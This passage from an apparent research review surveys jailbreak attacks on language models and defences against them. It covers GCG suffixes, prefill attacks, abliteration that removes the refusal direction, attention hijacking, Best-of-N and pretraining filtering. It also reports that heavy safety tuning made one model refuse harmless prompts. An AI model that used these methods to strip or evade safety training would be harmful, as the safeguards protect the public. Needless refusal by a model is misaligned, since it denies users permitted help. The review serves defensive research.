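| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Qi and colleagues ran GCG directly against each model, using ten 500-step searches and averaging the three most successful. The training contained no optimized suffixes, so the better resistance to GCG was a side effect. The training did teach resistance to prefill attacks directly, because the recovery examples were in effect prefill attacks followed by the right response.

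The length of the harmful openings used in training made a large difference. When they were at most 5 tokens long, a 5-token prefill succeeded only 3.0% of the time, but a 40-token prefill succeeded 41.8% of the time. Extra refusal training alone would not explain that pattern.

It could explain some of the fall in GCG's success rate, though. Qi and colleagues compared the new model with the original Llama-2-7B-Chat, not with a copy trained on the same requests with refusals alone. Their attack also used GCG's original target, an agreeable opening, which the new model had been trained to abandon. An attack that targeted words later in the answer might have done better, and Qi and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks may defeat their method. The model's scores on general benchmarks changed little, but those benchmarks don't test whether it refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

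Lyu and colleagues argue that depth is not enough either. They inserted a short harmful passage partway through a refusal and let the model continue. Even after refusing at length, the model could switch to giving harmful help. A chat user can't normally edit the model's answer like this, but the result suggests that a model has to be able to recover at any point, not only near the start.

### A direction for refusal

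At every layer, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) averaged the activations for 128 harmful instructions and for 128 harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other. This gave a direction in activation space for each layer and token position they examined, and they kept the one that controlled refusal best.

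"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" identifies a direction in chat models' activations that controls whether they refuse a request. Removing it largely stopped the models from refusing 100 harmful requests. When it was added, they refused even harmless ones. For example, a Gemma model declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Both effects appeared in all 13 models tested, which came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and ranged from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters.

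Editing the weights can make the same change permanent, and the result is called an abliterated model. The edit didn't always remove refusal completely. An edited Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 79.9% of HarmBench requests without a system prompt, but to only 22.6% with the model's default system prompt.

If refusal depends on one internal signal, called the refusal direction, a suffix may only need to suppress that signal. Arditi and colleagues tested this with a single adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B Chat, using 128 harmful instructions. The suffix reduced the signal to about the level seen with harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it strongly active. They point out that results from one suffix on one small model aren't a full explanation.

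Later studies suggest that refusal is more complicated. *Minionese* (2026), a paper on safety across languages, describes two such studies from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and some jailbreaks suppressed refusal even though the model still internally represented the request as harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, but steering a model along any of them had much the same effect on its behavior.

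In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) searched for suffixes that would suppress the refusal direction in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Suppressing it across all layers and positions worked better than suppressing it at a single layer and position. They conclude that refusal is spread through the model, though the broader objective may simply have been easier to optimize. Larger models resisted their attacks, but the researchers had limited computation, so the search may have stopped too early.

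### How suffixes capture attention

Attention is the part of a language model that lets one token draw on information from earlier ones. In the experiment on Qwen 1.8B Chat, the attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally drew on the harmful instruction. When the suffix was added, they drew on it instead.

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied this on a larger scale. They computed 1,200 GCG suffixes on Gemma2-2B, each for a single request, and tried them on 741 requests. The strongest suffixes worked on 20% to 60% of the requests. They then looked at the last few tokens of the chat template, which come between the user's message and the model's answer. When they stopped these tokens from drawing on the suffix, nearly all the successful jailbreaks failed. Copying the attention outputs at these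 tokens from a successful attack into a failed one made most of the failed attacks succeed.

GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much to the last template token as other added text, including hand-written jailbreaks, and the harmful request contributed less. Suffixes that dominated more tended to work on more requests, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.55 across 350 suffixes. Ben-Tov and colleagues found a similar relationship in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

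GCG suffixes made jailbreaks more successful even when the researchers had already supplied an agreeable opening for the model's response. For most suffixes, blocking the path from the suffix to the template tokens still defeated over 60% of these prefilled attacks. The suffix must therefore affect what the model writes after the opening, as well as the opening itself.

Ben-Tov and colleagues turned the finding into a defense by shrinking the strongest 1% of attention contributions to the template tokens to a tenth of their size. The attack success rate on a set of GCG prompts fell from 60.0% to 9.3% for Gemma2-2B and to 23.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. However, the suffixes came from searches on the undefended models, so a new search on the defended models might find suffixes that still work. The effect may also begin outside attention. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals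 Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* studied four small safety classifiers from the BERT family and traced the effect to early layers that process each token separately, with attention then carrying it to other tokens. Those classifiers label text rather than write answers, so the result may not hold for chat models.

### Does a long enough prompt always work?

A more general argument doesn't depend on how any model represents refusal. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved text generator, P₋, and a well-behaved one, P₊:

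P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

Safety training makes α, the weight of the bad component, very small. But a prompt changes the weights. If the prompt contains text that P₋ would be much more likely to write than P₊, the model's next words will come increasingly from P₋. Suppose that each such sentence multiplies the odds in favor of P₋ by e^β on average, where β measures how different the two components are. Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt of

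(1/β) × [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

sentences will then bring the model's expected behavior to within ε of the level guaranteed for the bad component, or worse.

The first term depends on the logarithm of 1/α, so safety training that makes the bad component much rarer adds little to it. With β = 5 and α at one in a billion, the term is about 4.1 sentences. Making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only 1.4 more. Training may also increase β, which Wolf and colleagues estimated was five times larger in a Llama 2 chat model than in the pretrained version. If so, log(1/α) would also have to grow fivefold to keep the first term from shrinking. They conjecture that RLHF may make bad behavior rarer yet easier to bring out with a prompt.

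The theorem requires α to be above zero, which is plausible because language models give almost any text some probability. Its other assumptions are more demanding. P₋ must behave badly after every possible prompt, and must remain distinguishable from P₊ however long the text becomes. The proof also builds its prompt by sampling from P₋, which nobody can extract from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues instead sampled from a copy of Llama 2 13B chat that they had fine-tuned to behave badly. About three sentences of its writing were enough to make the original model show the behaviors they tested, which were disagreeableness and anti-immigration views. But getting a model to express an attitude is much easier than getting long, accurate help with a crime, and the theorem covers only the next sentence the model writes.

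The theorem doesn't establish how hard it is for an attacker with limited resources to find a jailbreak. Someone who can fine-tune a harmful copy of the model doesn't need one, while an attacker without the weights has to find the right text some other way. Wolf and colleagues note that a limit on prompt length could in theory protect a model, but the limit would have to be very strict if harmful requests also took only a few sentences. Their formula gives an upper bound on the length needed, so shorter prompts may work, but it doesn't explain why 20 tokens of nonsense often do.

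*Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) restricts the attacker more realistically, letting them reword a request but not change its harmful subject. It assumes that safety training leaves harmful answers possible and that the model still gives meaningful answers to unusual wordings, and concludes that jailbreaks can't be ruled out. This result also shows that jailbreaks exist, but doesn't show that finding them is practical.

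Attackers can also try many random variations of a request until one works, which is known as Best-of-N jailbreaking. In tests on open models of intermediate size, *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found that the success rate doesn't follow a fixed power law as the number of attempts grows, contrary to earlier work. Developers therefore can't safely predict a persistent attacker's success rate by extending a curve fitted to a few attempts.

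### A deeper margin could raise the cost

Even if jailbreaks always exist, training could make them harder to find. Suppose that a suffix gives a model a 50% chance of starting a harmful answer, and that the model then has 20 chances to stop and refuse. If it continues 99% of the time at each chance, the attack succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.99^20, or 41%. If it continues 90% of the time, the attack succeeds only 6% of the time. To succeed more often, an attacker would have to change the model's preferences throughout the answer, using a suffix with a limited number of tokens. The recovery examples of Qi and colleagues fit this argument. So does the training method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026), which widened the margin between safe and unsafe answers beyond the first tokens and lowered attack success, though the paper's GCG test was a transfer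 attack.

The argument's weakness is that researchers usually measure the margin without an optimized suffix. Since suffixes affect more than the opening, a search could also find one that moves the 90% back toward 99%. The Purple Problem reports that GCG still broke the models trained with DPO, but needed longer suffixes and more steps, as the margin argument would predict. Retries would also reduce the benefit, since ten independent attempts would raise the 6% in the invented example to about 47%.

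### Tests that would separate the explanations

A good first step would be to add the control missing from the recovery experiment. Researchers could train one copy of a model on recovery examples and another on the same requests with ordinary refusals, then run new GCG searches against both. If shallow training is the main problem, the copy trained on recovery should resist much better, and it should keep that advantage when the search targets text further into the answer. If both copies resist equally well, the improvement came from the additional refusals.

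To test whether a suffix works only by suppressing the refusal direction, researchers could restore the signal along that direction while the suffix is in place. They would have to restore it only to the level that the same request produces without the suffix, because a large enough addition makes models refuse anything. If the model still complied, the suffix must be doing something else as well. A similar test for attention would rerun GCG against a model with the attention defense already switched on. If new suffixes worked without dominating attention at the template tokens, that would show that suffixes can also work in other ways.

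Researchers could test Wolf and colleagues' formula for jailbreak length on copies of a model saved during safety training. They would estimate α and β for harmful help and measure how many sentences of natural text it takes to jailbreak each copy. The number should stay within the formula's bound. If harmful help became much rarer and the required prompts grew far longer than the formula allows, its assumptions would not describe that model.

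To test the margin argument, researchers need to track the model's preference between complying and refusing throughout its answer during an attack. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) measures such a margin using lists of words typical of complying and of refusing. In 60 cases with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the margin still separated successful attacks from failed ones when the researchers changed the lists, even with only five entries. Few of the attacks succeeded, so the paper treats this only as a sanity check. With a reliable version, researchers could test whether a margin that looks deep on plain requests stays deep under suffixes optimized against the newly trained model, and whether those suffixes take more steps to find.

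## What refusal and preference training achieve under attack

A few hundred examples can teach a model to refuse many plainly worded harmful requests. Researchers usually jailbroke models trained this way quickly, while some models with more extensive safety training resisted attacks for much longer. It is harder to establish which part of the extra training made them more resistant.

### A few hundred refusals

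Many chat models built from the first LLaMA models had no deliberate safety training. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on Alpaca, a popular set of general instructions, and read its answers to 50 malicious requests. They judged 44 of the answers unsafe.

To find out how much safety data would fix this, they took 2,000 hostile questions from an Anthropic dataset. They used GPT-3.5 to reword the questions as instructions and to write safe answers, most of which were refusals. They then added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 Alpaca instructions and trained a model on each mixture.

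As few as 100 safety examples reduced harmfulness, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. The main judge was a model trained to predict people's harmfulness ratings. OpenAI's moderation tool and a blind comparison by two of the researchers gave consistent results. LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B showed similar patterns, and scores on general benchmarks barely changed. But with 2,000 safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave needlessly cautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless prompts, such as a question about where to shoot a photo.

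Bianchi and colleagues used only direct requests as harmful test prompts, and they expected expert attackers to find ways to jailbreak the models. One of their results suggested that the refusals were narrow. Models trained to refuse harmful questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained to refuse harmful instructions did, although the two training sets covered the same subjects. Optimized attacks have since confirmed their expectation. Checkpoint-GCG, for example, succeeded on 68% of requests, by a lenient count, against a Llama 3 model fine-tuned with their safety data.

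### Preference optimization and supervised fine-tuning

Preference optimization looked far more effective in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* by Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025). They ran GCG on 13 open models. Six of these, two each from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, had undergone RLHF or DPO to make them safer. The other seven, including Vicuna and Koala, had no preference optimization for safety.

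Meade and colleagues ran three searches per model, each for a single 20-token suffix that would work on 25 harmful requests. Each search ran for up to 24 hours, or about 1,730 steps on average, compared with 500 in the original GCG experiments. They tested each suffix on the same requests used to find it, which makes the attacker's job easier. Llama-Guard, an open classifier, judged the answers. On 256 answers, its labels agreed fairly well with manual ones (a Cohen's kappa of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level).

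They reported the change in ASR that the suffix caused:

ΔASR = max(0, ASR with the suffix − ASR without it).

If a model gives harmful answers to 20% of requests without a suffix and 70% with one, its ΔASR is 50 points. The subtraction matters because some models, including Vicuna, answer many harmful requests without any attack.

After 100 steps, ΔASR was still zero for Llama-2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β, but it had reached at least 40 points for every model aligned by supervised fine-tuning alone. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, two of the three full searches found suffixes that produced no harmful answers, and the average ΔASR was 4 points. Most preference-trained models had low averages, though results varied a lot between searches.

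Transfer attacks showed a similar gap. Meade and colleagues tried suffixes from 21 other models and groups of models. Almost none worked on Llama-2-7B-Chat or Starling-7B-β, but many worked on Koala-7B and on a model trained with the data from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. Suffixes that succeeded on the models aligned by supervised fine-tuning also worked on those models for new requests, including requests for hate speech, which the search for suffixes had not covered.

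Tests with plain requests gave little hint of this weakness. Meade and colleagues had made three of the supervised models themselves, starting from the Llama 2 7B base model:

- Saferpaca-7B learned from Alpaca instructions and the 2,000 safety examples of Bianchi and colleagues.
- SelfAlign-7B learned from examples that a language model had generated by following a short list of written guidelines.
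- DistilLlama2-7B learned to imitate the answers of Llama-2-7B-Chat.

On five sets of plain harmful requests, all three models were almost as safe as the preference-trained models, and DistilLlama2-7B gave fewer harmful answers on average than Starling-7B-β. But the GCG attack jailbroke all three within its first few steps.

### The method, the data or the model

The finished models differ in many ways besides whether their developers used preference optimization. For Llama 2, Meta combined several safety methods and trained on adversarial prompts. People also tried extensively to break several of the preference-trained models by hand before release.

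DistilLlama2-7B has the same pretrained base, chat template and system prompt as Llama-2-7B-Chat, so none of those can explain the gap in their resistance to GCG. Training on Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers taught DistilLlama2-7B to refuse plain requests much as Llama-2-7B-Chat does, but didn't give it the same resistance to GCG. That resistance must have come from something else in Meta's training, but this comparison can't separate the effect of preference optimization from that of the larger and more adversarial data Meta used with it.

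Only one pair of models in the study differs in training method alone. Meade and colleagues trained two copies of Sheared-LLaMA, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, on the same set of conversations with human preferences, using supervised fine-tuning for one and DPO for the other. GCG broke both about equally fast and equally often. Meade and colleagues suggest that the model was too small, or the data too limited, for DPO to work well. That may be right, but the apparent benefit of preference optimization still comes entirely from comparisons in which other things changed too. OpenChat-3.5-7B also complicates the case for preference optimization, because it resisted transferred suffixes without any preference optimization for safety.

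The searches may also have been weaker than their running time suggests. Meade and colleagues kept the suffix with the lowest loss, but Xiao and colleagues later found that this suffix can be far from the best one. The original GCG tests had already broken Llama-2-7B-Chat on most requests. The requests, prompts and judges differed, so these results are not directly comparable with a ΔASR. Still, they make it hard to accept Meade and colleagues' claim that preference-trained models are "extremely hard to jailbreak", and later attacks have broken Llama-2-Chat even more thoroughly.

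Resistance to GCG also doesn't guarantee resistance to other attacks. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports the following success rates, where DSN is a suffix search that also penalizes refusals.

| Attack | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, one attempt | 97.0% | 23.7% | 26.7% |
| DSN, one attempt | 79.3% | 85.7% | 18.3% |
| Code-based attack, one attempt | 60.3% | 47.3% | 78.9% |
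| Code-based attack, all attempts | 99.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Under GCG, Vicuna and Llama 2 rank in the same order that Meade and colleagues found. DSN reverses that order, and repeated code-based attacks remove nearly all the differences between models. The suffix attack results call for caution because the suffixes may have come from other models. Those used on GPT-3.5, where GCG succeeded on 98.3% of requests, must have come from another model because GPT-3.5 is closed. If those used on Llama 2 and Llama 3 also came from another model, the low GCG rates are evidence only that the suffixes transferred poorly.

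### More preference data, and training against probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* contains a small experiment on how the amount of preference data affects robustness. The experiment used DPO to train two models, Mistral 7B Instruct, which had little safety training, and an abliterated Llama 3 8B, on either 750 or 5,000 pairs of harmful and harmless answers.

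The paper mainly studies a different kind of training, which uses a probe. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, here to predict whether the text the model is writing is harmful. At each training step, the model answers some prompts, the probe scores the activations for each token of the answers, and an update pushes those activations toward what the probe classifies as harmless. A second loss term, based on the KL divergence, keeps the model's behavior on ordinary instructions close to what it was. The training uses no jailbreaks or example refusals.

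The method failed with a fixed probe. The model's activations moved to the side the probe labelled harmless, but its answers stayed harmful. The method worked when the researchers refitted the probe after every update, and worked best with 16 probes that the model had to satisfy at the same time.

The researchers tested the models on 40 requests from ClearHarm, a set of unambiguously harmful prompts. The table gives average StrongREJECT scores, from 0 (no harmful help) to 1. The judge was the language model DeepSeek v4 Flash.

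| Model | No attack | GCG | Prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| … with DPO on 750 pairs | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| … with DPO on 5,000 pairs | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| … trained against 16 updated probes | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Abliterated Llama 3 8B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| … with DPO on 750 pairs | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| … with DPO on 5,000 pairs | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
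| … trained against 16 updated probes | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Original Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.59 |

Training Mistral on 750 pairs made most plain requests fail but did little against either attack. Training on 5,000 pairs lowered the score on plain requests only from 0.15 to 0.11, but cut the prefill score from 0.66 to 0.27. This fits the suggestion that DPO needs enough data before it adds robustness, and it shows how a developer who tested only plain requests could stop training too early. On the abliterated Llama 3, however, all three scores were slightly worse with the larger dataset. The Mistral result is worth following up, but it is weak evidence because the test used only 40 requests and one model per setting.

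A low score in the GCG column is no evidence of robustness if the same model readily gives harmful help when asked directly. On the abliterated Llama 3, the GCG suffixes lowered the score from 0.76 to 0.34, so an attacker would have done better without them. After DPO on 750 pairs, the model scored 0.52 without an attack and 0.03 with the suffixes.

One possible cause is that the search used the same target opening for every request, a promise of a step-by-step guide. Unlike the original GCG targets, this opening did not name the subject, so a suffix may have led the model to write a guide to something else.

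The prefill results are more informative, because supplying an opening did not make the untrained models noticeably safer. Training against probes reduced the abliterated Llama's prefill score from 0.72 to 0.07, while the original Llama 3, with all of Meta's safety training, scored 0.59. The probe training never used supplied openings, so the resulting robustness to this simple attack was clearly incidental.

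Explicit refusals, though, made up at most 1% of the trained models' answers to harmful requests. The models often changed the subject, for example by answering a request about a bomb with a chicken recipe, or gave instructions with no usable content. Many answers, particularly from Mistral, were repetitive or broken text. Such answers are useless to an attacker, but producing broken text is not the same as recognizing a harmful request and declining it.

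Further training also removed the protection easily. Fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations raised the score of the Llama model trained against 16 probes from 0.09 to 0.83 on plain harmful requests, as measured by a newer version of the judge. The same fine-tuning raised the original Llama 3's score only from 0.11 to 0.12. A new attempt at abliteration raised the original model's score from 0.09 to 0.76 but hardly affected the probe-trained model.

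The researchers did not adapt their attacks to counter probe training. They cite earlier work in which attacks optimized against this kind of defense got around it, and they call their own results a proof of concept. An adapted attack would need at least a target that names the request and a search that finds suffixes that work better than no suffix.

### Reasoning about the rules

OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues described in 2024, teaches a reasoning model the safety rules directly, whereas ordinary safety training leaves a model to infer them from examples of good answers. The developers put the relevant rules in a prompt, have a model reason about them before it answers, and use another model to select the good examples. They then delete the rules from the prompts and fine-tune on the remaining prompts, reasoning and answers, so that the model learns to recall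 the rules and reason from them. Finally, they train it with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that has access to the rules.

In principle, this could reduce the weakness that GCG exploits. A suffix that makes an agreeable opening more likely has less direct control over an answer that comes after hundreds of tokens of reasoning. The reasoning might also help against unfamiliar jailbreaks, since the model can use it to compare any request with the rules.

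A related claim is that a model becomes more robust when it reasons for longer. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They did no adversarial training and only varied how much computation the models spent on reasoning. In one group of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text between two tags. The attacker controlled that text and tried to make the model answer either 42 or the correct answer plus one.

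The attacks included long lists of misleading examples, prompts that another language model could revise over up to 25 attempts, and optimized "soft tokens", which are numerical inputs that need not correspond to real words. On tasks where it was clear what counted as a failure, attack success rates fell as the model reasoned more, in many cases toward zero. They sometimes rose first, perhaps because a model needs a certain amount of computation to follow the attacker's instructions at all.

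On harmful requests, unlike arithmetic, more reasoning did not reliably reduce the success of a language model that attacked with reworded questions from StrongREJECT. The attacker often found a wording that the target model could answer without clearly breaking the rules, and even human raters often disagreed about whether such answers were harmful. Longer reasoning seems to help a model apply a clear rule to an odd input, but it can't settle what a vague rule forbids. The arithmetic results are therefore limited evidence about jailbreaks.

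*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) tested smaller open reasoning models. Longer reasoning again helped against prompt injection and attempts to extract information from the model. But if the attacker could read the reasoning, robustness fell as the reasoning grew longer. Each extra step may give the model another chance to reveal what the attacker wanted, even if its final answer is a refusal.

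The two sets of results are therefore compatible. OpenAI hides the full reasoning of its o1 models, and Zaremba and colleagues scored the models' answers, whereas anyone running an open model can read everything it writes. Hiding the reasoning does not fully solve the problem, because *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* describes practical attacks that work without access to it. Zaremba and colleagues tried one attack that pushes the model to think less, which would be a natural choice against any defense that depends on long reasoning.

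Zaremba and colleagues varied how much the same model reasoned, which isolates the effect of reasoning better than comparing two different models would. But their experiment doesn't show how much deliberative alignment contributes as a training method. To find out, a developer would have to train two copies of one reasoning model on the same harmful requests, teaching one to reason about the rules and the other only to refuse, and then attack both with the same amount of reasoning allowed.

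### Newer models are not always harder to attack

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) compared four generations of Google's open Gemma models and found that they did not become consistently harder to jailbreak from one release to the next, as they should have if safety training were steadily improving robustness.

The first version of the paper reported attack success rates of 68.7% for Gemma 3 and 33.9% for Gemma 4, counting every answer that was not a refusal as a success. A November 2026 revision counts an attack as successful only if the answer is also harmful, which lowers the rates to 33.7% and 12.3%.

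| Model | Plain requests, ASR | Evolved prompts, ASR | Evolved prompts, not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1, 7B | 5.2% | 21.3% | 59.4% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 5.2% | 19.0% | 45.5% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 11.3% | 33.7% | 68.7% |
| Gemma 4, 31B | 4.6% | 12.3% | 33.9% |

The attack was an evolutionary search, not GCG. It combined and altered readable prompts, using strategies such as role play and encodings such as Base64, and kept the best prompt for each combination of strategy, encoding and type of harm. The ASR is the share of these saved prompts that worked, so it is not comparable with the share of requests that GCG breaks. The search also gave some credit for relevant but harmless answers, which may help explain why so many of the saved prompts avoided a refusal without obtaining any harmful help.

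Mitra ran the search three times on each model. Gemma 3 had a higher attack success rate than Gemma 2 or Gemma 4 in every run, but three runs are too few for the usual tests of statistical significance. The results are also uncertain because the judge was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and a larger model confirmed only 34 of the 46 "harmful" verdicts that Mitra checked.

Even if the ordering is right, it can't be attributed to a change in safety training, because the models also grew from 7 billion to 31 billion parameters, Gemma 3 added image processing, and Google changed the training data and methods between generations. Mitra suspects that adding images disrupted Gemma 3's safety training but acknowledges that the data can't confirm this. Gemma 4 also processes images, yet it had the lowest ASR of the four. Its improvement was uneven: attack success on cybercrime fell from 83.3%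 for Gemma 3 to 1.9% for Gemma 4, but Gemma 4's rate on misinformation was still 52.8%.

Closed models show a similar pattern. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested three Claude models with single persuasive prompts and with a search that tries many prompts and develops the promising ones. Across both attacks, 2.72% of attempts succeeded on Fable 5, 5.76% on Opus 4.8 and 8.19% on Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. Most of the difference between the two Fable models came from the persuasive prompts, which succeeded in 33 of 7,826 attempts on Fable 5 and 597 of 7,826 on Fable 5.1. Anthropic may have changed many things between the two models, and people outside the company can't tell which changes mattered.

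### Harmless fine-tuning data

Developers often fine-tune a released chat model for a particular job, and this can weaken its safety training even when the new data is harmless. In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on six datasets. Starting from the same model removes many of the differences that complicate the Gemma comparison. They ran three automated attacks on each copy with HarmBench's default settings and judged the results with its classifier.

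| Fine-tuning data | Examples | GCG | AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 13.8% | 21.3% |
| Electrical engineering | 1,131 | 15.0% | 23.8% |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 52,002 | 16.3% | 23.8% |
| Law | 500 | 18.8% | 23.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 476 | 18.8% | 23.8% |
| Harmful requests with harmful answers, first set | 4,948 | 35.0% | 50.0% |
| Harmful requests with harmful answers, second set | 4,994 | 56.3% | 70.0% |

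The harmful datasets did obvious damage, but the effect of the other four is much less certain. Every GCG rate in the table is a multiple of 1/80, which suggests a test set of 80 requests. If so, the increases from harmless data are only one to four extra successes, and a second run of the same search could easily change the count by that much. The rate rose with every harmless dataset, and the changes under PEZ, the third attack, were similarly small, but Pandey and colleagues did not report repeated searches that would show how much the rates vary by chance.

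GCG also did worse than AutoPrompt on every copy, including the original, although AutoPrompt was clearly weaker in the original GCG experiments. This reversal suggests that GCG performed well below its potential on this model with the default settings, so a small change in its success rate might disappear with a longer search.

Pandey and colleagues also looked for features of the data that predict vulnerability, and found that datasets with more toxic text led to higher attack success, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. The reported p-values, around 0.001, match what you would get by treating all 18 combinations of dataset and attack as independent results, but there were only six datasets. Two of them were both very toxic and full of harmful answers, and the correlation may show little more than the difference between those two and the rest.

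The harmless datasets don't isolate the effect of subject matter either. Alpaca has about a hundred times as many examples as the legal or cybersecurity data, and the researchers stopped training each copy when its loss reached a fixed value rather than after a fixed number of steps. A copy could be more vulnerable because of the subject, the amount of data or how far training had moved the model from its starting point. Separating these effects would require samples of equal length from each subject, the same number of training steps, and several training runs and attack searches for each. It would also require a control set of harmless conversations with responses generated by the original model, since any fine-tuning might weaken its refusals a little.

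## Does filtering or rewriting the pretraining data help?

All the training covered so far starts from a base model already trained on a great deal of harmful text. In 2023, Zou and colleagues asked whether changes to pretraining might help, and several groups have since removed harmful text from the pretraining data, rewritten it, or added refusals and safety labels. Such changes could lower an attack success rate either by keeping the model from learning harmful information or by teaching it to refuse to give that information. A suffix of 20 nonsense tokens can overcome a refusal but can't supply facts the model never learned.

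### Missing knowledge and refusal

Let c be the chance that a model tries to help with a harmful request, and k the chance that its help is correct if it tries. Then

share of requests that get correct harmful help = c × k.

Suppose one model was trained on the subject but usually refuses (c = 5%, k = 80%), and a second was never trained on it but usually complies (c = 80%, k = 5%). Both give correct harmful help on 4% of requests. If an attack raises c to 90% for both, the first gives correct help on 72% of requests and the second on 4.5%. The results also depend on the judge. Before the attack, a judge that counts any attempt to help would score the first model at 5% and the second at 80%, while a judge that checks the facts would score both at 4%.

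A perfect record of refusals therefore doesn't show that a model lacks harmful knowledge. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) tested four open models that gave no harmful answers to 100 plain requests when they always chose the most likely next token. The researchers then followed other likely continuations of each answer to a fixed length, had a judge label the results, and added up the probabilities of the harmful ones. The total was 0.004 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.211 for Mistral-7B, about 50 times as high. But when they put the requests into 18 jailbreak templates and took the highest total, it rose to 0.907 for Qwen and 0.782 for Mistral. Once a template got past its refusals, Qwen was at least as likely as Mistral to produce harmful text, despite its much lower total on plain requests.

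### Filtering out a subject

Developers who remove a whole subject from the pretraining data are trying to lower k. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters, some of them without text on biology that might help someone make a weapon. They used a language model to list technical terms from about 24,000 relevant documents. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. They tested for dangerous knowledge indirectly, by asking the models relatively harmless questions.

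When the filtered models had to rate each possible answer without seeing the others, they did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing material, whereas earlier safeguards added after pretraining typically failed within a few hundred steps. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites later work that also found filtering much harder to undo by fine-tuning. Among models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more in the larger ones.

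O'Brien and colleagues also ran a universal GCG attack, which looks for one piece of text that works on many questions. On average, the filtered models withstood it better than models protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. But none of these models had been instruction-tuned, so they had no trained refusals for the attack to overcome. The test measured only whether GCG could draw out knowledge. It drew out little of what the filter had kept from the models, which is valuable protection but different from resisting a jailbreak.

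The protection disappears if someone supplies the missing facts. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models and the unfiltered model all did well. A chatbot that can search the web might therefore find the information its developer removed from the training data, although the user could also search for it directly.

Filtering also requires identifying the text to remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes accurately labelling such large datasets as the main difficulty, and proposes confining the unwanted knowledge to particular parameters that developers can later delete. "Safety filtering" may not even target dangerous knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data, and leaves tailored detection of individual harms to future work. Beam's developers also gave the model safety training afterwards,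 so a low attack success rate for the finished model would not show that the filtering had helped.

### Filtering and rewriting harmful text in general

Removing toxic or generally harmful text is a different task, because a model needs little specialist knowledge to be abusive or to agree to a harmful request. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and compared several ways of handling such text. They scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5, then made the following changes:

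- **Filtering:** They kept only pages that scored 0.
- **Rewriting with context:** A language model rewrote harmful pages to explain the danger or the history. For example, it turned a page about postcards of lynchings into a conversation between a parent and child about racism.
- **Refusal dialogues:** The most harmful pages became conversations in which an assistant declines a request and explains why.
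- **Moral education:** A language model turned those dialogues into articles about why the behavior is wrong.
- **Warning tags:** The researchers scattered a special marker through harmful text. A method called SafeBeam then used the marker when the model wrote answers, dropping the half of the candidate continuations that were most likely to lead to it.

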